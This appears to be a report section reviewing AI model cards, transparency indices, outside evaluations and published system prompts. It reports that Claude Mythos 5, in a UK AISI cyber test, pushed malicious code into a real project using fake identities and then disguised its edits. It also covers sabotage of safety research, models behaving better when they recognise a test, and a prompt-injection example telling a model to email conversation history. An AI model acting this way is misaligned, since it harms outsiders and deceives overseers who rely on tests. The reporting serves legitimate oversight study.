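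Cases where a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before are better evidence of a decline. In its GPT-4 card, OpenAI explained how reviewers and automated systems enforced its usage rules through warnings, suspensions and bans. Its 2025 card for o3 had far less on enforcement. OpenAI also named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024, but named no provider a year later. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped publishing the size of its training data. These examples show that some companies became more secretive, but not how much disclosure fell overall.

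### Marking the documents themselves

The index measures what a company discloses to the public, whether in a system card or elsewhere. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documents themselves. They looked at the documentation for five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models for others to download, and found 947 different section names. Developers put information about how to use a model under 97 different headings, information about its evaluation under 52, and licence information under eight. Someone reading a single card can cope with this variation, but it makes comparing hundreds of cards with software very hard.

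Mamirov and colleagues then built their own checklist, weighted towards safety. Safety evaluation is worth 25 points out of 100 and critical risks 20. Basic details of the model and its training data get 15 each, and intended use gets 10. The remaining 15 points cover inputs and outputs, hardware and energy, and risk mitigation. The paper's text gives the number of items as 23, but its table lists 36.

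A program scores each item by searching the web for relevant documents and passing them to three language models. Each labels the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the program uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

The critical-risk section, for example, has 20 points: five for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, five for cyber risk, four for harmful manipulation, four for child safety and two for privacy. Suppose a developer describes its weapons and cyber tests in detail, gives manipulation and child safety a sentence each, and leaves out privacy. It earns ten points for weapons and cyber risk and none for privacy. Mamirov and colleagues don't specify how many points a brief mention earns. If it earns half the points, the developer gets 14 out of 20, and if it earns nothing, the developer gets ten. Across a whole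 card, this scoring choice could easily move a developer up or down the ranking.

By their count, xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The 50 models lost the most points on deception by the model (148), hallucinations, meaning invented facts (124), and child safety (116). Each item is worth four points per model, so the maximum loss on each was 200.

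These figures depend on the labels being right, and Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers. Wan and colleagues tested a similar program on the six companies whose reports their own team had written. On average, it found information that people had missed on 13 questions per company and missed information that people had found on eight. Experts also had to remove passages that only looked relevant. A program like this seems to be a good way to find documents, but it is less reliable for assessing what they contain.

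Keyword counts have a similar weakness. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model and run or alter it on their own machines. The developer can then hardly monitor users or stop misuse, and the card may be the only safety information users get.

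Of the 500 models, 498 had a card, and 376 of the cards had safety-specific fields. Licences were also common (425), but only 106 cards referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists things people may not do with the model. The number of safety-related keywords in a card was almost unrelated to how often people downloaded the model. It depended much more on the developer. Meta and Google used many such terms, while Alibaba's Qwen team used few.

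A keyword match shows only that a card mentions a subject. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety passages are general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and don't describe a test or a failure. The 75% figure for cards with safety fields therefore probably overstates how many contain anything a downstream developer could act on. The count of usage policies may be too low. Alibaba has a policy for Qwen, but its cards don't mention it, so Chae and colleagues didn't count it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, and counting their policy would raise the share with a policy from 21% to about 40%. Leaving it out is defensible, since a policy that users never see is unlikely to restrain them.

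### Why the rankings disagree

xAI ties for last place in the index, with 14 points out of 100, yet it is among the leaders in the Atlas. Timing probably accounts for some of the gap. The index team scored Grok 3, which was xAI's flagship model in May 2025, and found no information about its risks. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1, which xAI released that November with a card that dealt at length with refusals and dual-use risks.

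The scoring weights matter at least as much. In the Atlas, training data is worth 15 points and hardware, software and energy another five, so a developer could disclose nothing about them and still score 80. In the index, a developer that discloses nothing about what went into its model loses up to 34 points. The index also has questions on whistleblower protection, government contracts and numbers of users, which the Atlas leaves out and few developers would think to put in a system card.

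The same difference explains most of Anthropic's middling rank. It earned three of the 34 points on inputs but 43 of the other 66, or nearly two-thirds, on questions much closer to the subject matter of a system card. Anthropic also did better than OpenAI in almost every area. It earned every point that OpenAI earned except two, which were for disclosing the terms of a bug bounty and a policy on deleting user data.

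Anthropic responded to its draft scores but did not write its own report, which may also have lost it points. The seven companies that wrote one averaged 54, while the six that didn't averaged 25. Companies that write their own reports can include unpublished facts that the index team could not have found. But companies that decline may also be more secretive, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the reports.

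A Norwegian review is more favorable to Anthropic on some points. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the research institute Simula, compared the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* credits Anthropic with disclosing more than the other two companies about how its model compares with competitors' models and about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. This is compatible with the score of 46 out of 100 in the index, because a company can disclose more than its closest rivals on these two subjects and still publish nothing on energy or cost. CAISS adds that Anthropic has stopped disclosing some details about contamination that it used to give.

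None of these scores measures whether a developer's claims are true or its model is safe. In the index, a company earns the point for publishing its risk tests whatever the results, and a detailed false claim would earn as many points as a detailed true one. A company can even earn a point by admitting that it lacks a figure, such as energy use, and naming the supplier that has it. IBM's score of 95 therefore means that IBM documents its model unusually well, not that the model is less dangerous than Claude.

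### Results that are hard to compare or repeat

Readers often cannot compare two developers' test results, even when both publish them. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) described this problem in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* in September, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released models within about a week. They had collected 22 model and system cards with supporting pages, about 476,000 words in all, for the trading-card website of their newsletter, Free Systems. They put the average system card at about 30,700 words, which is too high for 22 documents with that total, so the average may cover only the longer ones.

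Campsie and colleagues found that developers often run different tests. When they run the same test, they may use different versions of it, give the model different tools or let it reason for longer. As a result, there can be very little direct evidence about which of two models is better, even when both releases include a large table of scores.

Campsie and colleagues accept that developers sometimes need new tests. Models score close to the maximum on several familiar benchmarks, so small differences in score mean little. But a test that only one company runs can't show how that company's model ranks against others.

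*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which gathers published scores and records how testers obtained them, covers 213 results for GPT-5 on 118 benchmarks, reported by 19 organisations. For 202 of these results, the record lacks the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers, the maximum answer length, or both. On one mathematics benchmark, MATH-500, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. A gap that large could reverse a ranking, and readers can't tell what caused it without the settings.

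Scores from outside testers can be as hard to repeat as a developer's own. Only 27 of the 213 results came from OpenAI itself, so at least 175 of the incomplete ones came from other testers.

CAISS also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's card, because Anthropic used internal testing software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or versions of the model that the public interface doesn't offer. CAISS considers these practices common among frontier developers. Publishing a temperature setting would not make these results reproducible. When Simula published the review, nobody could have rerun the tests even on the public model, because Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with a US export control directive.

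The review's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The main example comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic included in the card. According to Simula, the institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test its own behaviour. But in its launch announcement, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

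Both statements can be true. Anthropic based its claim on an automated assessment of many kinds of misconduct, including deception and helping users do harm, and the overall level can stay flat while one kind becomes much more common. How serious a sevenfold increase is also depends on the starting rate, which Simula's article does not give. Still, sabotage of safety research is among the behaviours safety researchers worry about most, and a reader who saw only the launch announcement would not have learned of the change.

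Anthropic's own results support one of CAISS's other two examples, the decline in handling self-harm. The other, that the model and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, is too sweeping given the model's record result on Gray Swan's benchmark.

CAISS found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers them an industry-wide problem. It considers a few practices specific to Anthropic, including a safeguard that reduced the model's performance without notifying users. Anthropic was more forthcoming in the summary at the front of its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. There it described the safety results as mixed compared with Mythos 5 and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

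### Late and missing cards

Developers have released some models before publishing their documentation, and others without any. The best-known delay of 2025 involved Google's Gemini 2.5. Stanford HAI describes its model card and technical report as significantly delayed, and British lawmakers questioned Google about its public commitments to release such documents.

Part of the difficulty is deciding when a card is due. Google told the index team that it may release a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to trusted testers, then to a small portion of users, and finally to everyone. It was describing its releases in general, not offering an excuse for Gemini 2.5. But a developer that works this way can regard a model as unfinished while members of the public are already using it, and the card is as useful to those early users as to later ones.

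Meta's Llama 4 had a model card but no technical report. The report for an earlier model, Llama 2, listed subjects that the model should treat with caution, including terrorism, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. Wan and colleagues found no such list for Llama 4 anywhere. They also found that Meta had stopped describing its training stages and the instructions it gives to people who create training data. These omissions would not show up in a check of whether Llama 4 had a card, but they contributed to a fall in Meta's score from 60 to 31, the second-largest drop in the index, after Mistral's.

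Ask Sage's *Canonical Provider Documentation*, a software vendor's list of documents for the models it offers, lists "no formal card" for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano and refers readers to the launch post instead. A vendor's list is weak evidence that a card doesn't exist, but it helps show how OpenAI usually handles its smaller models. The GPT-5 card covers GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and o4-mini shares a card with o3.

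Sharing one card between a large model and a small one is reasonable for the most dangerous abilities, since the small model is normally weaker than the large one that the developer tested. It works less well for everyday reliability. The small model may invent facts more often or refuse different requests, and customers who choose it because it is cheap can't learn this from the large model's results.

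xAI's documentation has grown with successive models. After publishing nothing on the risks of Grok 3, it issued a card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and another for Grok 4.20 in April 2026. Campsie and colleagues nevertheless call Grok 4.6, from August 2026, the first Grok model with any kind of extensive card. Whether xAI's earlier models count as undocumented therefore depends on how much a reader expects of a card. Mamirov and colleagues had placed xAI among the best-documented developers nine months before.

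In 2025, American developers that published cards late or not at all were at worst breaking their own promises. Under California's SB 53, a delay like the one for Gemini 2.5 could now expose a large company to a fine, unless it could show that the early release was mainly for evaluation. The act would do little about the other gaps, because a small model may fall below the computing threshold, and a developer can supply everything the act requires without writing a technical report of the kind Meta omitted.

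### How long a card should be

Developers who do publish on time face complaints that their cards are too short or too long. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on new cards, has made both. In *GPT 5.5*, he noted that OpenAI does not produce the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes with every release. He found OpenAI's card "stingy" right after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Opus 4.7. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said of Anthropic's 319 pages that at some point a reader has to skip things, and he passed quickly over material that had changed little since the previous three cards.

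Mowshowitz wanted more evidence from OpenAI and less repetition from Anthropic. A developer could meet both requests by clearly marking what is new since its last card. Few readers are as patient as he is. Campsie and colleagues admire his commentaries, some of them book-length, but they also see the need for them as a sign that the cards have become hard to follow.

Page counts are a poor measure of disclosure. Anthropic's cards are the longest on average in the Free Systems collection, yet its Fable 5 card has little information about training data. Google's total depends on whether one counts its safety reports as well as its model cards.

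Several of these researchers would rather add a short standard summary than shorten the full report. Mamirov and colleagues propose 20 to 30 essential fields for every high-impact model, including its intended use, the exact names of the main benchmarks and the known areas of risk. Developers would also publish the fields in a machine-readable format, so that anyone could compare hundreds of models without searching through 97 different headings. The Free Systems trading cards do something similar for human readers. Both formats would make omissions easy to spot, but the scores would be comparable only if developers also agreed to run some of the same tests under the same conditions.

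## Outside checks and insiders' accounts of what the cards claim

A checklist can show that a developer published its risk tests, but someone has to examine the model or the company's records to find out whether the results are right. Some outside testers test a model before release, and the developer publishes their findings in its card. A few reviewers see confidential material under an agreement with the developer. Everyone else has only the published documents and, after release, the model itself.

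### Testers whose findings appear in the card

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an assessment of how well the model could do AI research, conducted by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group that tests frontier models. According to METR (2026), Anthropic paid nothing, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

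Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR had access to the model and its written reasoning for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. One required the model to do open-ended research and write a report on it.

An assessment like this shows whether a competent outsider interprets the developer's evidence as the developer does. Ten days of testing might also expose a gross error, such as a model being far more capable than its scores indicate, but that is too little time to confirm 212 scores.

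The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) designs and runs more of the testing itself. It tested early versions of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, for sabotage of safety research. In one test, the institute gives the model research tasks, such as changing the behaviour of a hypothetical future model, and checks whether it undermines them unprompted. In another, the institute has the model take over partway through an attempt at sabotage to see whether it continues. A high score on the second test would not show that the model starts sabotage by itself, so readers need to know which test a figure comes from. Anthropic's June card included the institute's results for Mythos 5, among them the sevenfold increase that the CAISS reviewers thought Anthropic had played down.

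Developers decide which outsiders get to test their models. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, four weeks after the institute published an account of serious misconduct by Mythos 5 in a test it had run. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators.

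### Reviewers with confidential material

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as low. On 20 October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

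Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, but they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

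Their reason for agreeing matters for later models because a model that lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe is fairly safe whatever its inclinations, but each more capable release weakens that protection. If Anthropic had shown that its alignment training worked, or that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, readers would have more reason to expect the next model to be safe too.

The review also bears on Anthropic's system cards. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes separate arguments that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Its case against hidden misalignment rests partly on its alignment assessment, which is also the subject of the longest chapter in the June card. Mythos 5 is one of the two main models in the risk report. METR's doubts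 about the methods therefore also apply to much of that chapter, at least where Anthropic uses it to argue that the model has no hidden dangerous tendencies. They don't show that any particular result in the card is false.

METR had made a similar criticism earlier, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The February 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. METR, which also saw non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating.

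METR had much fuller access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had revised this threshold after the June card, so the finding doesn't directly contradict the card. It does suggest that the question was closer than readers of the card could tell, since Anthropic had based its judgment there on its staff's experience and unpublished measures of its research speed.

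The public still can't retrace METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Its agreement with Anthropic let METR say when its findings depended on redacted material, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions are more serious because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently.

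| METR's work on Anthropic, 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment in the Mythos 5.1 card, September | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus ten business days with the model | Could review and edit; METR signed off |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Assessment of automated research, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

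Confidential access also lets reviewers study models that have no card yet. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning. The companies also provided non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI labs. Gyges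 argued that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules that accountants follow.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can publish a criticism but can't stop a release. The social ties are a conflict of interest, though they haven't kept METR from publishing unwelcome findings about Anthropic. Later agreements have widened METR's access. For an investigation of other security incidents, Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks and transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information.

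### The June card and the July test

In the June card, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as roughly as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.8, with a tendency to take reckless or destructive actions to finish a task. Seven weeks later, the model did far worse in a test by the UK institute than readers of the card would probably have expected from that description.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. The institute gave AI agents a task such as finding a protected piece of data and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations.

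| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting real-world harm. The institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but some of the activity dated from 25 July.

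The institute accepted part of the blame. It had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. This doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because they sometimes acted the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

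The rate of nine runs in 43 is also a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave like this elsewhere. The task was unusually hard, and the runs were not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The institute also tested configurations that were not commercially available, whereas a customer using Fable 5 would have had the cyber classifiers switched on.

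The card still gave some warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both of these tendencies in earlier system cards. That is a fair defence of the cards as lists of tendencies, but they were less useful as a guide to severity. "Reckless" could describe an agent that deletes the wrong files, whereas Mythos 5 had tried to deceive a stranger over a sustained period. The institute, which had tested the model for the card, also wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

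The card's "very low" rating concerned the risk of catastrophe, and a failed attack on one software project falls far short of that, so the incident does not disprove the rating either. Anthropic nevertheless raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report, before the September card.

Anthropic's public account of the incident became more critical of the model over time. Anthropic first called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, it had studied the transcripts and described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

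### When a model recognises a test

The July incident is unusual evidence because the model targeted real people. Most alignment results in a card come from staged situations, where evaluation awareness can make a model look better aligned than it is.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 of 100 test tasks, it will misbehave in about two of the other 20, and the rate in its system card will be 2% instead of 10%. If its successor behaves the same way in real use but recognises 95 of the tests, the reported rate will fall to 0.5%, which will look like a large improvement.

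Developers can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it might be in a test. That count is a minimum, since a model such as Mythos 5 can recognise a test without mentioning it. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

A model can also be wrong about being in a test, or use the idea as an excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July exercise in simulations for the UK institute. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. This was true in the simulations, but the reasons it gave were invalid, and it had reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.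 UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A developer that dismissed such cases as role-play could omit from its card behaviour that later caused trouble outside the test.

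Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated exercise, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The attack rate alone can't settle this, since both explanations predict a lower one. A test that the model couldn't distinguish from real work would help, but it is hard to build one safely. After the incident, the institute began adding finer controls on internet access to its cyber ranges, and it now has to keep the ranges realistic enough that models don't recognize them as tests.

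### What readers can find without special access

Readers who have only the published documents can check whether the arguments are consistent and what has changed since the last version. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post from a cybersecurity perspective, did this the day after Anthropic published the 186-page report. It found that two of the four risk ratings had become more severe, those for misalignment and for known chemical and biological weapons. In the weapons category, Anthropic had disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. If any card from that period presented those classifiers as complete protection, it was wrong, and neither Anthropic nor its readers knew.

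Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, read the same report closely. He praised parts of it but objected that Anthropic had published it without an external review and had left out cyber risk. He also went through lapses that Anthropic had disclosed late in the document. Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure, trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and in one instance let unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources.

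The lapse over written reasoning matters most for interpreting the cards. It resembles Google's training mistake, after which the model mentioned its cheating less often. If grading also made Claude less likely to mention misbehaviour in its reasoning, the absence of such mentions in Anthropic's alignment tests would be weaker evidence that it behaved well. Readers can't tell whether grading had this effect or, if so, how large it was.

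In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that safety claims are often too vague for outsiders to verify, including what companies say about losing control of AI. For example, companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more concrete evidence, and prefers this to having auditors check the existing claims.

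Another argument for keeping long voluntary reports is that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports to see how rivals handle problems such as monitoring, though the documents rarely have enough practical detail. Publication also lets scientists who have less to gain from fast development contribute and judge whether an outside evaluator did a good job. Anthropic's redactions left them only partly able to judge METR's November assessment.

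Amodei has defended Anthropic's record by appealing to a "race to the top", in which one company raises the standard for others by showing that responsible development is possible. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei counts Anthropic's extensive reports and cards among the costly steps it has taken for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps came at substantial cost, but thinks a company can be the best available alternative and still fall short of what the situation requires.

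The strongest practical reason to keep the norm may be that critics depend on it. They know about the classifier gap and the training lapses because Anthropic disclosed them. Anthropic might have looked better if it had published only what California requires. Companies that disclose the most will keep attracting this kind of criticism, and if readers hold every admission against the company that made it, its rivals will have a reason to disclose less.

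### The author of OpenAI's safety reports

Employees can see how a company produces its reports, including what there was time to do and which concerns got attention. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied 12 OpenAI launches. He left after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026.

Robinson wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wanted frontier labs to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. He thought the main problem was OpenAI's culture, which he called "broken". He repeated that criticism in a radio interview with Simon (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

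He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. In one of his examples, OpenAI's AI systems breached Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

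OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices and slows down when needed. The claim about slowing down has some support, since Cotra noted in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

Robinson criticizes the conditions in which OpenAI tests and releases models, so he can be right even if every number in the company's cards is correct. A card can accurately report the tests that staff had time to run without showing which ones they would have added with another month. Robinson is one former employee, and others may see the same launches differently. But he was responsible for the documents that were supposed to justify those launches, and he concluded that the company should have been more careful.

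## Published instructions: system prompts and behaviour specifications

Anyone can read some of the instructions that developers give their models. Developers use behaviour specifications in training, for example to decide which answers to reward. The finished model then processes a system prompt at the start of every conversation. Both documents can help explain behaviour that a system card only measures.

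### How a system prompt works

The system prompt and the user's messages are both ordinary text, but the developer has trained the model to follow the system prompt when the two conflict. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content. If a user then asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach, the model should refuse.

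Text the model fetches with its tools, such as a web page, ranks lowest. In another example, a user asks for a basketball score, and one search result contains a command to ignore the model's instructions and email the user's conversation history to an attacker. The model should disregard the command and report the score. The prompt-injection tests in system cards measure how reliably a model disregards such commands.

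A business that builds a product on a developer's model can add its own prompt, and some products let users write standing instructions too. OpenAI ranks these instructions in its Model Spec and calls the ranking the chain of command. The Spec's most basic rules, including bans on certain harmful content, bind both businesses and users, but a business can override some defaults. A user's standing instructions rank below the business's prompt, which the user usually can't see.

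Developers can change a system prompt much faster than they can retrain a model. They edit the text, and new conversations use the new version. According to Neumann and colleagues, Anthropic moved within months from letting Claude write about sexual or violent themes, within limits, to ruling out graphic sexual or violent fiction. A change to a specification affects a model only when the developer trains the model accordingly, but it then affects every product that uses that model.

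Neumann and colleagues point out that developers rarely report systematic tests of their system prompts. Readers therefore often know what a developer asked the model to do but not how often it complied.

### Who publishes what

Anthropic announced in August 2024 that it would publish the system prompts for its Claude apps, which was rare at the time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*. Anthropic's archive of these prompts starts in July 2024 and keeps old versions, so readers can see what changed.

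Sources disagree about which companies besides Anthropic publish their system prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, credited both Anthropic and xAI with doing so. It found no transparency about the prompts for frontier systems at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Five months later, software developer Simon Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products.

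Willison's statement leaves out xAI. After two incidents of unauthorised changes to its Grok chatbot's prompt, the second in May 2025, xAI posted Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised to keep them up to date. The repository covered Grok on its own website and on X, and included text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers. The institute's entry is now a year old, though, and xAI had already let the repository become outdated once, in July 2025.

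The institute's verdict on OpenAI is fair for ChatGPT but not for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI released the Codex command-line program as open source, with what looks like its entire prompt for GPT-5.5, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported in April 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes its chat prompts but not those for its coding agent, Claude Code, or for Claude Cowork. Willison (2026) regretted this omission in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* in September.

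| Developer | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Constitution; one version of the core chat prompt, with its history | Other versions of the chat prompt; tool descriptions; Claude Code and Cowork prompts |
| OpenAI | Model Spec; Codex prompt | ChatGPT prompts |
| xAI | Grok prompts for its website, X and programming interface, as of November 2025 | Some instructions that Grok ran on in July 2025 |
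| Google and Meta | No prompts for frontier systems, as of November 2025 | Chat prompts |

Anthropic's archive also covers less than many readers probably assume. By late November 2026, Anthropic stated on the index page, *System prompts*, that for current models the archive has one version of the core prompt, the one used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic doesn't publish. The page had no such warning about a month earlier.

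### What readers learn from the texts

Comparing successive versions of a system prompt often reveals more than reading one. Willison had Claude Code turn Anthropic's archive into a version history, which let him see every word Anthropic had added or removed between Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 4.7, released in April.

Several of the additions address habits that annoy people. Anthropic told Claude to keep its answers short, to attempt a task before asking about minor details, and to stop trying to prolong a conversation that the user wants to end. Other additions restrict Claude's responses. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no specific numbers for diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation, even to help the user set healthier goals. Once Claude has refused a request on child-safety grounds, it should treat every later request in that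 conversation with "extreme caution". Either rule could lead Claude to resist a harmless question because of something the user wrote much earlier. Measuring how often this happens requires tests, because the text doesn't show it.

Some lines correct the model's factual errors. The Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump was president. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny this, because its training data ended too early and covered Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. Opus 4.7 had more recent training data, and Anthropic dropped the line.

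Anthropic later did something similar for news about itself. It gave Claude Opus 5 a notice about the export controls that had forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. According to the notice, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. Willison describes the notice's purpose as keeping Claude from giving wrong answers about the episode. But Anthropic also told Claude to treat the controls like any other political topic, giving a fair account without personal opinions, and to link to Anthropic's own statement. The wording looks even-handed, and since Anthropic was a party to the matter, it helps that readers can check it for themselves.

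Deletions are harder to interpret. Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", then removed the rule for Opus 4.7. Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused them, but the same rule is in the September prompt for Fable 5.1. The habit may have returned in a different model, or it may never have gone away. The prompts rarely include Anthropic's reasons for a change.

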